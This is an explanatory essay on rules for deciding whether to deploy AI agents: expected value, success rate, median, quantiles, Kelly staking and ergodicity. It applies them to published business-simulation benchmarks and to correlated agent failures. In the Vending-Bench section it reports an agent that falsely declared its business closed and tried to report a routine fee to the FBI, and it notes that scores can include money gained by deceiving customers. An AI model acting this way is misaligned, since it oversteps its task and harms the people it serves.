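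People who supply the numbers may also have an interest in the decision. In one of Rostek's examples, a planner asks citizens how dense a highway network they want. If the planner builds the average of their answers, almost everyone exaggerates to pull it their way. Building the median answer removes this incentive, because an answer above the median has the same effect however high it is. A company has the same problem when it asks its departments what an agent is worth to them, and using the median partly solves it.

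### Choosing another quantile

The economist Charles Manski developed the general form of the rule in a 1986 working paper, published as *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988). A person picks a quantile, such as the median or the 10% quantile, and chooses the option for which that quantile is highest. Changing the values of outcomes doesn't affect the choice as long as their order stays the same. Manski also studied a related rule that chooses the option most likely to exceed a critical value. If the critical value is zero and an agent succeeds when it beats the baseline, this is the success-rate rule.

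Rostek derived the rule from five conditions on a person's choices, whereas Manski did not derive it from axioms. Her central condition is that each option has a pivotal event, and that outcomes outside this event can change without affecting the choice, as long as the better ones stay better than the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay worse. A person who meets all five conditions maximizes one fixed quantile *τ* between 0 and 1. A *τ* of 0 gives the strict worst-case rule, 0.5 gives the median rule, and 1 gives the best-case rule. Rostek also cites Christopher Chambers's theorem that quantiles are essentially the only rules that rely on rankings alone and never rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

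A lower *τ* expresses more caution. Manski explains this by treating a quantile as a forecast. The median is the best forecast for someone who minds an outcome $10 below the forecast as much as one $10 above it. The 10% quantile is the best forecast for someone who minds a shortfall nine times as much as an excess of the same size.

For the four agents from the worked example, the choice of quantile decides everything.

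| Quantile | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +1,000 | +20 | +60 | +10 | A |
| 50% (median) | −100 | +20 | +60 | +10 | C |
| 25% | −100 | +20 | −40 | +10 | B |
| 1% | −100 | −2,000 | −40 | −5 | D |

A deployer who finds the median too bold and moves to the 25% quantile switches from C to B, the only agent of the four that loses money on average. The theorems of Manski and Rostek about caution don't rule this out, because they apply to options whose cumulative distributions cross once, where one option has better low outcomes and the other has better high ones. The distributions of B and C cross twice, because B is worse at the very bottom, better in the lower middle and worse again at the top.

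### A budget that compounds

The best-known argument for the median concerns gambles in which gains and losses multiply. Suppose an agent manages a budget, and each round multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) use this gamble in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* to argue against expected value. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the expected budget grows by 5% per round. After 100 rounds, it is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting budget.

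The final budget depends only on the number of heads, and the median number is 50. One head and one tail together multiply the budget by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median final budget is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the starting budget. The agent needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. Sequences with 65 or more heads occur less than 0.2% of the time but account for more than 90% of the mean final budget.

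The agent could stake only a fraction *f* of the budget each round. A head then multiplies the budget by 1 + 0.5*f* and a tail by 1 − 0.4*f*. To make the median as large as possible, the operator maximizes the average logarithm of the multiplier,

½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*).

The derivative is zero when 0.5/(1 + 0.5*f*) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4*f*). Cross-multiplying gives 0.5 − 0.2*f* = 0.4 + 0.2*f*, so *f* = 0.25. This is called the Kelly fraction after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published the method in 1956. More generally, if a staked dollar gains *b* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *a*, the fraction is *p*/*a* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

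| Share staked each round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.86 | 3.46 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 11.8 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.005 | 131.5 | 14% |

Raising the stake above a quarter lowers the median and widens the spread. Of the figures in the table, only the mean improves. Ethier (2004) showed that Kelly's method maximizes the median more generally, not only in the limit of very long sequences.

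A deployer who keeps the stake constant over 100 rounds should stake nothing to maximize the 5% quantile, 11.5% of the budget to maximize the 25% quantile, and 38.5% to maximize the 75% quantile. Here a lower quantile does mean more caution, as expected from the theory.

Training can also push an agent towards the wrong stake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, normally maximizes expected reward. In this game, that means staking everything. The paper reports an experiment that trained agents on the coin toss with PPO, a standard algorithm. The agents' budgets shrank, though less than under a policy of staking everything. An operator who gives such an agent a real budget may therefore want to cap its stakes from outside.

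### Whether long-run growth should replace expected value

Peters and Gell-Mann use the coin toss to argue more broadly that an expected value is relevant to a large group that shares its resources, or to an individual whose average over time converges to it. A process is called ergodic if its average over time converges to its expected value. The budget in the coin toss is not ergodic, because its mean grows while almost every individual budget shrinks. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore define rational choice as maximizing the growth rate over time, and claim that this makes utility functions unnecessary. Peters repeated the argument in *Nature Physics* in 2019 and accused economists of assuming ergodicity without checking it.

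Breiman, a statistician, proved in 1961 that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is the best long-run strategy both for reaching a distant target quickly and for ending with a large fortune after a fixed number of rounds. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), critics accepted this result and disputed only the claim that every investor should follow the strategy.

The economist Paul Samuelson was the most persistent of those critics. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 1971) rejected the belief that, over enough rounds, maximizing growth comes close to maximizing expected utility for everyone. For a deployer whose utility from a final budget *W* is −1/*W*, which gives losses heavy weight, the best stake in the coin toss is about 12.5%, half the Kelly fraction. That stake is the same for ten rounds or ten million, because multiplying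 the budget by a constant only rescales this utility and leaves each round's problem unchanged.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) granted that someone who maximizes growth will almost certainly end up ahead of him after enough rounds. After 100 tosses, a 25% stake is ahead of a 12.5% stake 62% of the time. But if only 42 tosses come up heads, the 25% stake leaves 31% of the starting budget, while the 12.5% stake leaves 65%. About one sequence in 15 has 42 heads or fewer. A deployer can therefore prefer the more cautious policy even while knowing that the bolder one usually ends up ahead.

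Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes a related point with a standard investment problem. Let *μ* be the expected return on a risky asset, *r* the return on a safe one and *σ* the risky asset's volatility. To maximize growth, an investor puts a share (*μ* − *r*)/*σ*² of their wealth into the risky asset. To maximize expected utility, for a common family of utility functions, the share is (*μ* − *r*)/(*γσ*²), where *γ* measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two shares are equal when *γ* is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. On this view, the growth rule is expected utility maximization with everyone's risk aversion fixed at 1.

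Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those for decisions that a person makes once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. They also describe a case where the growth rule gives an absurd answer. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth each round by 10 with probability 99.99% and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). The first has the higher average growth rate because the second's rare loss is so extreme. But more than 99.9% of the time, the second ends with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it.

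The median also favors the second process, so the median and the growth rate are different rules. They agree in the coin toss because its outcomes are mild and it has many rounds. When there are only three rounds and a disaster is extremely unlikely, the possibility of disaster greatly lowers the growth rate but doesn't affect the median.

Even in less extreme cases, the growth strategy may need very many rounds to pull ahead in risky ventures, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows. In the coin toss, staking a quarter of the budget each round takes roughly 870 rounds to give a 95% chance of finishing above the starting budget. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the strategy but lists very large bets in favorable short-term situations among its drawbacks. Such bets are a bigger problem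 when the odds are estimates. If heads actually comes up 46% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 7%, and staking a quarter of the budget makes the median budget shrink.

The critics are right that growth is not a universal standard of rational choice. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods offer little insight into one-shot gambles, though they consider such gambles unrealistic because any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. So their theory doesn't support the median where it seems most attractive, when an operator runs an agent only once. It also doesn't support the median for agents A to D, whose gains and losses are fixed sums. These sums add up over repeated rounds instead of multiplying, so the best agent by the growth rule is the one with the highest expected gain per round, which is A.

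The case for the median still holds as a warning about compounding stakes. A positive expected return per round is almost no guide to where a single budget will probably end up, and a deployer who stakes more than the Kelly fraction accepts a worse typical result and a wider spread in exchange for rare large gains. But a firm that split its budget among 1,000 agents with independent coins, and redivided the total equally after every round, could stake everything and still expect a median of about 130 times its starting budget.

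The warning is not always a reason to prefer the median to expected value. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can earn 90 points per trip by a direct route, with a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip, or 80 points by a safe route. For one trip, the direct route has the higher expected value, about 89 points. Over 50 trips, its expected total is only about 3,500 points, compared with 4,000 for the safe route, because a destroyed robot earns nothing more. But the robot has a 60% chance of surviving all 50 trips, so the median total for the direct route is 4,500. Maximizing the median therefore still means taking the direct route, even though the safe route has the higher expected total over the whole period.

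### Agent B and the size of a rare loss

The main objection to the median is that it ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. If B's rare loss is $2 million instead of $2,000, its expected value falls to about −$39,980, but its median is still +$20. This insensitivity protects the median from a broken grading script, but it also makes the median useless when the loss is real. A deployer who accepts Rostek's central condition at the median must accept that this difference doesn't matter, and most people who consider B would then reject the condition.

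Rostek herself advises against quantile maximization where the spread of outcomes is a concern. Choosing a lower quantile still misses losses rarer than its cutoff. The 1% quantile reflects B's loss, but it would miss the same loss if B failed on 0.5% of tasks. Value at risk has the same weakness because it is also a quantile.

Manski raises a milder version of the problem, that quantile rules treat too many options as equal. For example, the improved version of C has the same median as the original, even though it dominates the original. He suggests breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third. A deployer could use this method to choose the version of B that loses $2,000 over the one that loses $2 million. But the method only helps when the medians are exactly equal. If the more dangerous version gained $20.01 on an ordinary task, it would have the higher median, and the deployer would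 choose it without comparing a second quantile.

The median can also be unstable when an agent succeeds about half the time. C has only two possible outcomes, so its median jumps from one to the other instead of changing gradually. At C's success rate of 55%, the median is +$60. At 49%, it would be −$40, a drop of $100, while the expected value would fall by only $6, from $15 to $9.

In real work, the average outcome can also be a gain when the median outcome is a loss. With GPT-5, the one-try GDPval procedure saves money on average, but its median outcome is a loss of about $87 because the model succeeded only 39% of the time. If a company with hundreds of such tasks followed the median, it would turn down a reliable saving.

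### Head-to-head win rates

Under the median rule, the agent in effect competes against the baseline. Many AI evaluations compare systems this way. GDPval, for example, uses blind comparisons with professionals. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with some convention for ties.

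Win rates share the median's main advantages. A judge only has to say which answer is better, and one severe failure counts as a single defeat. They also share its main weakness, because they ignore how much better one answer is than the other. If B and D each handled separate tasks, B would win 98% of pairings, because its usual gain of $20 is more than D ever earns. C would beat each of the other three agents in more than half of pairings, so a deployer who relied on win rates would choose C, as under the median rule, even though A has a much higher expected value.

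Win rates can also fail to rank agents. Suppose three agents, Red, Blue and Green, each have three possible scores, all equally likely.

| Agent | Possible scores | Mean | Median | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | Blue, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| Blue | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 | Green, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| Green | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 | Red, in 5 of 9 pairings |

Red beats Blue because its 9 is higher than all three of Blue's scores, and its 2 and 4 are both higher than Blue's 1. The other two results follow in the same way. A company could replace Blue with Red, Red with Green, and Green with Blue, and each new agent would beat the one it replaced. Ranking the agents by their medians avoids this cycle because each agent has a single number, but it puts Blue first even though Blue loses to Red more often than not.

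Testing all the agents on the same tasks does not necessarily remove the cycle. Suppose each agent gets its lowest score on a hard task, its middle score on a medium one and its highest on an easy one. Green then does best on the hard task, Blue on the medium one and Red on the easy one. Each agent beats the next on two tasks out of three, so the cycle is stronger than before. The same pattern can occur in majority voting, where three voters with different rankings can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A.

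Leaderboards usually convert comparisons into a single rating per system. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each system a positive strength *s* and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). No set of strengths can produce a cycle. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from the three pairings above, the model would give Red, Blue and Green the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie, without showing that each agent usually beats one of the other two and usually loses to the other.

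Comparing every agent with the same opponent removes the cycle, but which agent has the highest win rate can then depend on the opponent. If the current process always scores 2.5, Green beats it every time and the other two beat it two-thirds of the time. Blue has the highest win rate if the process always scores 5.5, and Red does if it always scores 8.5. The relevant opponent for a release decision is therefore the process that the agent would replace, and a high rating against other agents is a poor substitute for a comparison with that process.

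## Published agent results judged by the four rules

Each run of a simulated business ends with a sum of money, so a deployer can calculate an agent's net value directly. Researchers have published results from repeated runs for many models, so the four rules can be applied to real agents.

Most of these studies ran each model only three or five times. That is enough to find agents on which the rules disagree, but not enough to justify releasing any of them. An agent that causes a disaster in 5% of runs has about an 86% chance of completing three runs without one. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is also the same as the single worst run, because each run makes up at least a fifth of the results.

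### Five model runs and one human run

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model made five runs.

If the baseline is keeping the $500, the ranking of the two best models of early 2025 depends on the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher expected value, ending with $2,218 on average compared with $907 for o3-mini. But o3-mini had the higher success rate, making money in four of its five runs compared with three for Sonnet. Sonnet lost $24 in its worst run, and o3-mini lost $131.

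Gemini 1.5 Flash was more like agent A. It ended with $572 on average, but four of its five runs failed within days without making a sale. No run ended below $476, so the successful one must have ended with between about $860 and $955. This model passes the expected-value rule and a loss limit of $50, but it fails the median rule and any success threshold above 20%.

The $24 loss in Sonnet's worst run may also understate the damage such an agent could do, because the score counts only money and stock, not the emails a real company would have to deal with. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to restock before its order had arrived, announced that the business had closed, and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

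Backlund and Petersson also had one person do the task for five hours. The person ended with $844, which was less than Sonnet's average but better than every model's worst run. The second comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because five runs give a model more chances to do badly. If the person and a model had the same distribution of results, each of the six runs would be equally likely to be the lowest, so the person would beat the model's worst run five times out of six. The worst of five runs falls on average at the 17th percentile, compared with the median for a single run.

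A fair comparison of worst runs would need five human runs of the same length. The participant's run covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini ran for as many as 222. The participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts, but no further human runs were done to test this.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The headline score is the year-end balance averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. That average is enough to apply the expected-value rule but not the other three. For the human comparison, the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, now estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports an average of about $5,700 for Claude Fable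 5, or 9% of that estimate.

### What the best run hides

Chen and colleagues report the best run on their own benchmark instead of the average run. In the benchmark, an agent manages a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are from sales data and simulated social media. The run ends early if the company's cash falls below zero.

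Sixteen models made three runs each. For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues used the run that left each model with the most cash, or its longest run if all three went bankrupt. Even on this measure, only three models finished above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Net of the starting money, its three results were about +$10.3 million, −$1 million and −$1 million. The mean is +$2.8 million and the median is −$1 million.

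Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt in one run. For each model's remaining run, Chen and colleagues chart the cash balance but don't list the final amount. That amount must lie between zero and the model's best result, which gives the ranges below.

| Net value, $ million | Mean | Runs above the starting $1 million | Worst run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +3.2 to +7.4 | 1 or 2 of 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 to +11.6 |
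| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.8 | 1 of 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.2 to +0.6 | 1 or 2 of 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 to +1.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | −0.9 to −0.6 | 0 of 3 | −1.0 to −0.6 | −1.0 to −0.6 |

Opus 4.8 made $1.4 million in its best run, but it may have lost money on average. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, so it ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol on worst run and median, although it lost at least $635,000 in every run. A deployer who required a model to pass either of those rules would release neither Qwen 3.7 Max nor GPT-5.6 Sol.

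Reporting the best run favors erratic agents. An agent with a one-in-three chance of success has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. The best of three runs is the monetary equivalent of pass@3, and it is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a deployer gets only one run. Chen and colleagues do list the number of bankruptcies next to each best result, so a careful reader can see the problem.

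The results also depend on the software around the model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both performed worse in their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex respectively, than in the researchers' simpler setup. A company that planned to use one of those tools would have to test the model in that tool.

### Comparing agents with a simple program

So far the baseline has been the starting money, but a company usually has another way to run the business. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model. It concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts only computing capacity and support spending, keeping prices and other spending fixed. The program ended with $15.8 million, more than any model's best run. With this program as the baseline, every run of every model has a negative net value, and all 16 models fail all four rules.

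The program's $15.8 million is a best-run figure too, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions on the same random seed as the models' runs and kept the best one. The program also bought advertising on the channels that the simulator's internal table lists as most effective, which the agents had to discover for themselves. A real manager therefore could not count on matching its result.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer baseline, a rule-based program that uses only the information available to the agents. The agents manage 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The simulated demand draws on sales records from 99 real machines. Orders take three days to arrive, and staff must visit a machine to refill it, at 35 yuan per machine per day. The rule-based program forecasts demand from the last 30 days of sales,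 restocks weekly and adjusts prices by trial. It ended with 211,000 yuan.

Shi and colleagues ran five models three times each and published the mean and standard deviation of each model's results. With three results per model, the median must be within 0.71 standard deviations of the mean, and the lowest result must be between 0.58 and 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. These limits hold for both of the usual standard deviation formulas.

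| Final assets, thousand yuan | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs beating the program | Worst run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 3 of 3 | 261–290 | 285–333 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0 of 3 | 125–139 | 137–160 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 0 of 3 | 95–118 | 115–153 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0 of 3 | 87–97 | 95–111 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0 of 3 | 40–67 | 62–121 |

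All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the program and none of the other 12 runs did, so GPT-6.1 Sol is the best choice under all four rules. Whether the other four models pass depends only on the baseline. They fail every rule when the baseline is the program, but pass every rule when it is the starting 40,000 yuan, because all 15 runs ended above that amount.

Kimi K3's standard deviation is 45.6% of its mean, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Sonnet 5.5. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product in the warehouse and no recent sales of it, but ordered 80 more. Kimi K3's median could still be higher than Sonnet 5.5's, even though its mean is lower. Sonnet 5.5's results were more consistent, but well below the program's.

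GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is large, but all its runs took place in the same simulated world. Shi and colleagues tested the program in three worlds, where its results varied by only 1.1% of their mean, but did not test the models in all three. It would also be risky to assume that growth continues at the same rate beyond 180 days, because in 13 of the 15 runs assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on.

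### Counting the cost of inference

The AutoVend results above leave out the cost of inference (what a company pays to run the model). Shi and colleagues also report how much each model's assets grew per dollar of inference, which lets us estimate that cost. The last column below subtracts this estimate, assuming 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Model | Asset growth, yuan | Inference cost per run | Growth per dollar, yuan | Net value compared with the program, yuan |
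|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,000 | about $241 | 1,117 | +97,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,000 | about $15 | 7,023 | −63,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94,000 | about $3 | 31,010 | −77,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,000 | about $19 | 3,235 | −108,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 52,000 | about $27 | 1,920 | −120,000 |

Ranking the models by growth per dollar of inference puts DeepSeek first and moves GPT-6.1 Sol from first to last. Subtracting the inference cost from each model's result leaves the original order unchanged, because even the most expensive model costs only about 1,700 yuan per run. GPT-6.1 Sol would keep its advantage over the program until inference cost about 58 times as much. DeepSeek would do worse than the program even if its inference were free. Growth per dollar doesn't show this because it measures growth from the starting capital.

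The ratio would be more useful to a company with a tight inference budget and many vending machines. Such a company could run DeepSeek on about 80 separate networks for the price of one GPT-6.1 Sol run, and the networks' assets would grow by about 7.5 million yuan in total. But it would need 1,600 machines and 3.2 million yuan in starting capital, and the program would still do better than DeepSeek on every network.

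Inference costs matter more for small businesses. GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage over the program is about 4,900 yuan per machine. If managing one machine took as much inference as managing 20, inference costs would take up about a third of that advantage. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the best runs of the top three models cost between $153 and $348 each, which is trivial for a company that may gain or lose millions.

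### Profit, survival and losses along the way

The final balance also doesn't show how a business reached it. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a vending task that lasts a simulated year. A run ends early if the business has lost $500 or if the agent goes 20 days without placing a successful order. Each model made five runs with different random seeds. Ten models faced refunds, phishing, machine faults and late deliveries, and four of them also ran a version without these incidents.

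With incidents, the models rank differently by profit than by number of completed runs. The three most profitable models, GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the year in all five runs. Hy3 Preview came fourth with an average profit of $1,555 but completed only one run, because it stopped ordering stock in the other four. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 earned $747 and $338 but completed every run. Qwen3 Max lost $427 on average but completed two.

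Hy3 Preview's success rate depends on what the owner wanted. None of its five runs went bankrupt, so all five survived by Cheng and colleagues' definition, but only one provided a full year of service. Cheng and colleagues also keep a stopped run's profit at its last value, whereas a real owner would go on paying costs or have to find someone else to run the machine.

GLM 5.1 and Opus 4.6 have almost the same average profit, $2,884 and $2,834, but Opus 4.6's results are spread about four and a half times as widely. The published intervals imply that GLM 5.1's worst run earned at least $2,160 and Opus 4.6's worst run earned at most $2,110. The bounded-downside rule therefore favors GLM 5.1, while the median-outcome rule could favor either.

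For the version without incidents, Cheng and colleagues also report the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall in profit from an earlier peak. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Model | Final profit | Average profit over the year | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $742 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $125 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $728 |
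| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | $702 |

The size of a fall is most useful when compared with the reserves available at the time. A business that has already earned $5,000 can survive a fall of $742 that would bankrupt one with only its first $500. Ranking the models by largest fall would usually be a mistake, because it would put Gemini 3.1 Pro last even though it has the highest profit. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had a slightly smaller average fall but went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

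A large fall can still matter to an owner who could have stopped the agent earlier. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but finished its best completed run with $33,000. An owner who let the agent continue only while it stayed near its peak might have kept most of that money.

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's average also combines very different outcomes. Two runs went bankrupt and lost about $500 each, so the other three must have earned about $1,160 on average. Cheng and colleagues also tested a fixed script that earned $1,365, although it stopped after 101 days on average. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro passes the expected-value rule when compared with doing nothing but fails it when compared with the script.

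### Where the rules choose differently

The table below applies the rules to six choices from these studies. "No agent" means keeping the starting money, and success means ending with more than that unless the table gives another definition.

| Choice | Expected value | Success rate | Worst run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini (Vending-Bench) | Sonnet | o3-mini | Sonnet | not reported |
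| Gemini 1.5 Flash or no agent (Vending-Bench) | Gemini | no agent | no agent | no agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or no agent (CEO-Bench) | GPT-5.6 Sol | no agent | no agent | no agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen 3.7 Max (CEO-Bench) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen | Qwen |
| Hy3 Preview or Kimi K2.6 (AhaBench, with incidents) | Hy3 | Kimi, if success means a full year | unclear | unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or the program (AutoVend) | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |

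In the second and third rows, the case for the agent depends on a single successful run. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $10.3 million once and lost $1 million twice, so it would break even at a success rate of 1/11.3, or about 9%. Its observed rate of one in three is well above that, but an agent with a true success rate of only 5% would still have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. Someone who favors expected value could reasonably ask for more runs before betting $1 million on the result.

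Most of these simulations also make the bounded-downside rule easier to pass than it would be in practice. Bankruptcy ends a run in CEO-Bench and AhaBench, so an agent can lose little more than its starting money. CEO-Bench also leaves out security and legal compliance, where a failure could cost a real company more than it owns. The scores also don't distinguish between money earned honestly and money earned by deceiving customers.

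## How often the agent runs and whether its failures coincide

Each result in the business simulations was a total over months of decisions, while the figures for agents A to D cover a single task. The unit of decision is the span over which a deployer adds up outcomes before applying a rule, such as a task, a day, a year or everything that all copies of the agent do. Expected value gives the same answer whatever the unit, but the other three rules can give opposite answers for different units.

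### From one task to a thousand

On a single task, A usually loses $100 and B usually gains $20, so A fails the median rule and B passes it. The next table shows the total results over 1,000 independent tasks.

| Agent | Expected total | Chance of a profit | Median total | Worst-5% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$230,000 | almost 100% | +$230,000 | about +$197,000 |
| B | −$20,400 | about 0.5% | −$20,400 | about −$39,900 |
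| C | +$15,000 | almost 100% | +$15,000 | about +$11,700 |
| D | +$7,750 | almost 100% | +$7,750 | about +$7,400 |

Under every rule, A now ranks first or ties for first, and B ranks last. Even the worst 5% of A's totals are large profits.

A does not pass the median rule when it runs one task, but it does when it runs two. Over two tasks, A makes a profit unless it fails both, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%, so its median total is +$900.

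B takes longer. In any series of up to 100 tasks, one failure costs more than all the other tasks can earn, so B makes a profit only if every task succeeds. The probability that all *n* tasks succeed is 0.98^*n*, which is 50.3% for 34 tasks and 49.3% for 35. The median total therefore drops from +$680 at 34 tasks to −$1,320 at 35 and stays negative for every longer series.

A manager who applied the median rule separately to each of 1,000 tasks would always run B and never A. A manager who applied the rule to all 1,000 tasks together would run A and not B.

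A contract that uses a success-rate rule has to define what counts as one run. If each task is a run, B succeeds about 98% of the time and A about 30%, however many tasks they do. If each run is a batch of tasks and 90% of batches must make a profit, B passes with batches of up to five tasks, while A needs batches of at least seven.

As the number of tasks increases, the worst losses can grow before they shrink. C's worst-5% average is −$40 for one task and about −$170 for a dozen, and it becomes positive only at around 50 tasks. With a $50 limit on the total loss, C passes for one task, fails for a dozen and passes again for a hundred.

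### One fault in every copy

Now suppose that all of B's failures come from one shared fault, which has a 2% chance of being present and spoils all 1,000 tasks if it is. B's expected total is still −$20,400 (0.98 × $20,000 − 0.02 × $2,000,000). But its median total is now +$20,000, so it passes the median rule again. B has a 98% chance of making that profit and a 2% chance of losing $2 million. Its worst-5% average is −$788,000, a thousand times the figure for one task. If A's tasks also succeeded or failed together, A would have a 70% chance of losing $100,000 and would fail the median rule again.

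Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of *ρ*, the total over *n* tasks has a standard deviation of *σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *σ* is the standard deviation for one task. Relative to its mean, this total varies as much as the total of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.1, both 1,000 tasks and a million tasks are equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

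Copies of an agent have the same model, instructions and tools, so an ambiguous instruction or a faulty update can affect all of them at once. Using different models removes only some of these shared causes of failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that agents built on different models typically still have the same prompt template, the same source of evidence and overlapping training data.

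A shared fault may be easier to stop than scattered failures, though. If B's fault is present from the first task and someone shuts the agent down after 50 failures, the loss is $100,000 instead of $2 million, and the expected total rises to +$17,600. The expected total stays positive as long as someone stops B before its 490th failure. If the failures were independent, shutting B down after a few of them wouldn't make it profitable, because each task would still lose $20.40 on average.

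### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same mission, scoring the results with fixed rules rather than a model judge. In 6,000 missions, two copies of the mid-size model mistral-small-24b failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the time. If these failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Both copies failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did.

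In that test, the second agent received the first one's work and could have inherited its mistakes. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong association between the failures of agents that worked separately. Replacing the second copy with another company's model reduced the 90% to 79%.

Hard missions may explain much of the overlap, because a mission that defeats every agent counts as a shared failure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergencies, cautions that task difficulty may also explain why failures recur when one model repeats a task. A deployer's total still averages out if the agents in its fleet work on different tasks, because the hard ones are then a small and fairly steady share, but not if all the agents get the same hard task on the same day.

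*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in agents' results into differences between queries and differences between repeated runs of the same query. Differences between queries accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation on GAIA, depending on the model, and 50% to 71% on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning. By the formula above, an agent that handles one GAIA query a thousand times is only as predictable as one that handles about one to three different queries.

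The runs themselves may still be independent. In limited checks on coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found no further dependence among five runs after accounting for each problem's pass rate. Repeated runs on a problem are then like tosses of one biased coin, with the same chance of passing each time however often the agent runs.

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not reduce the overlap.

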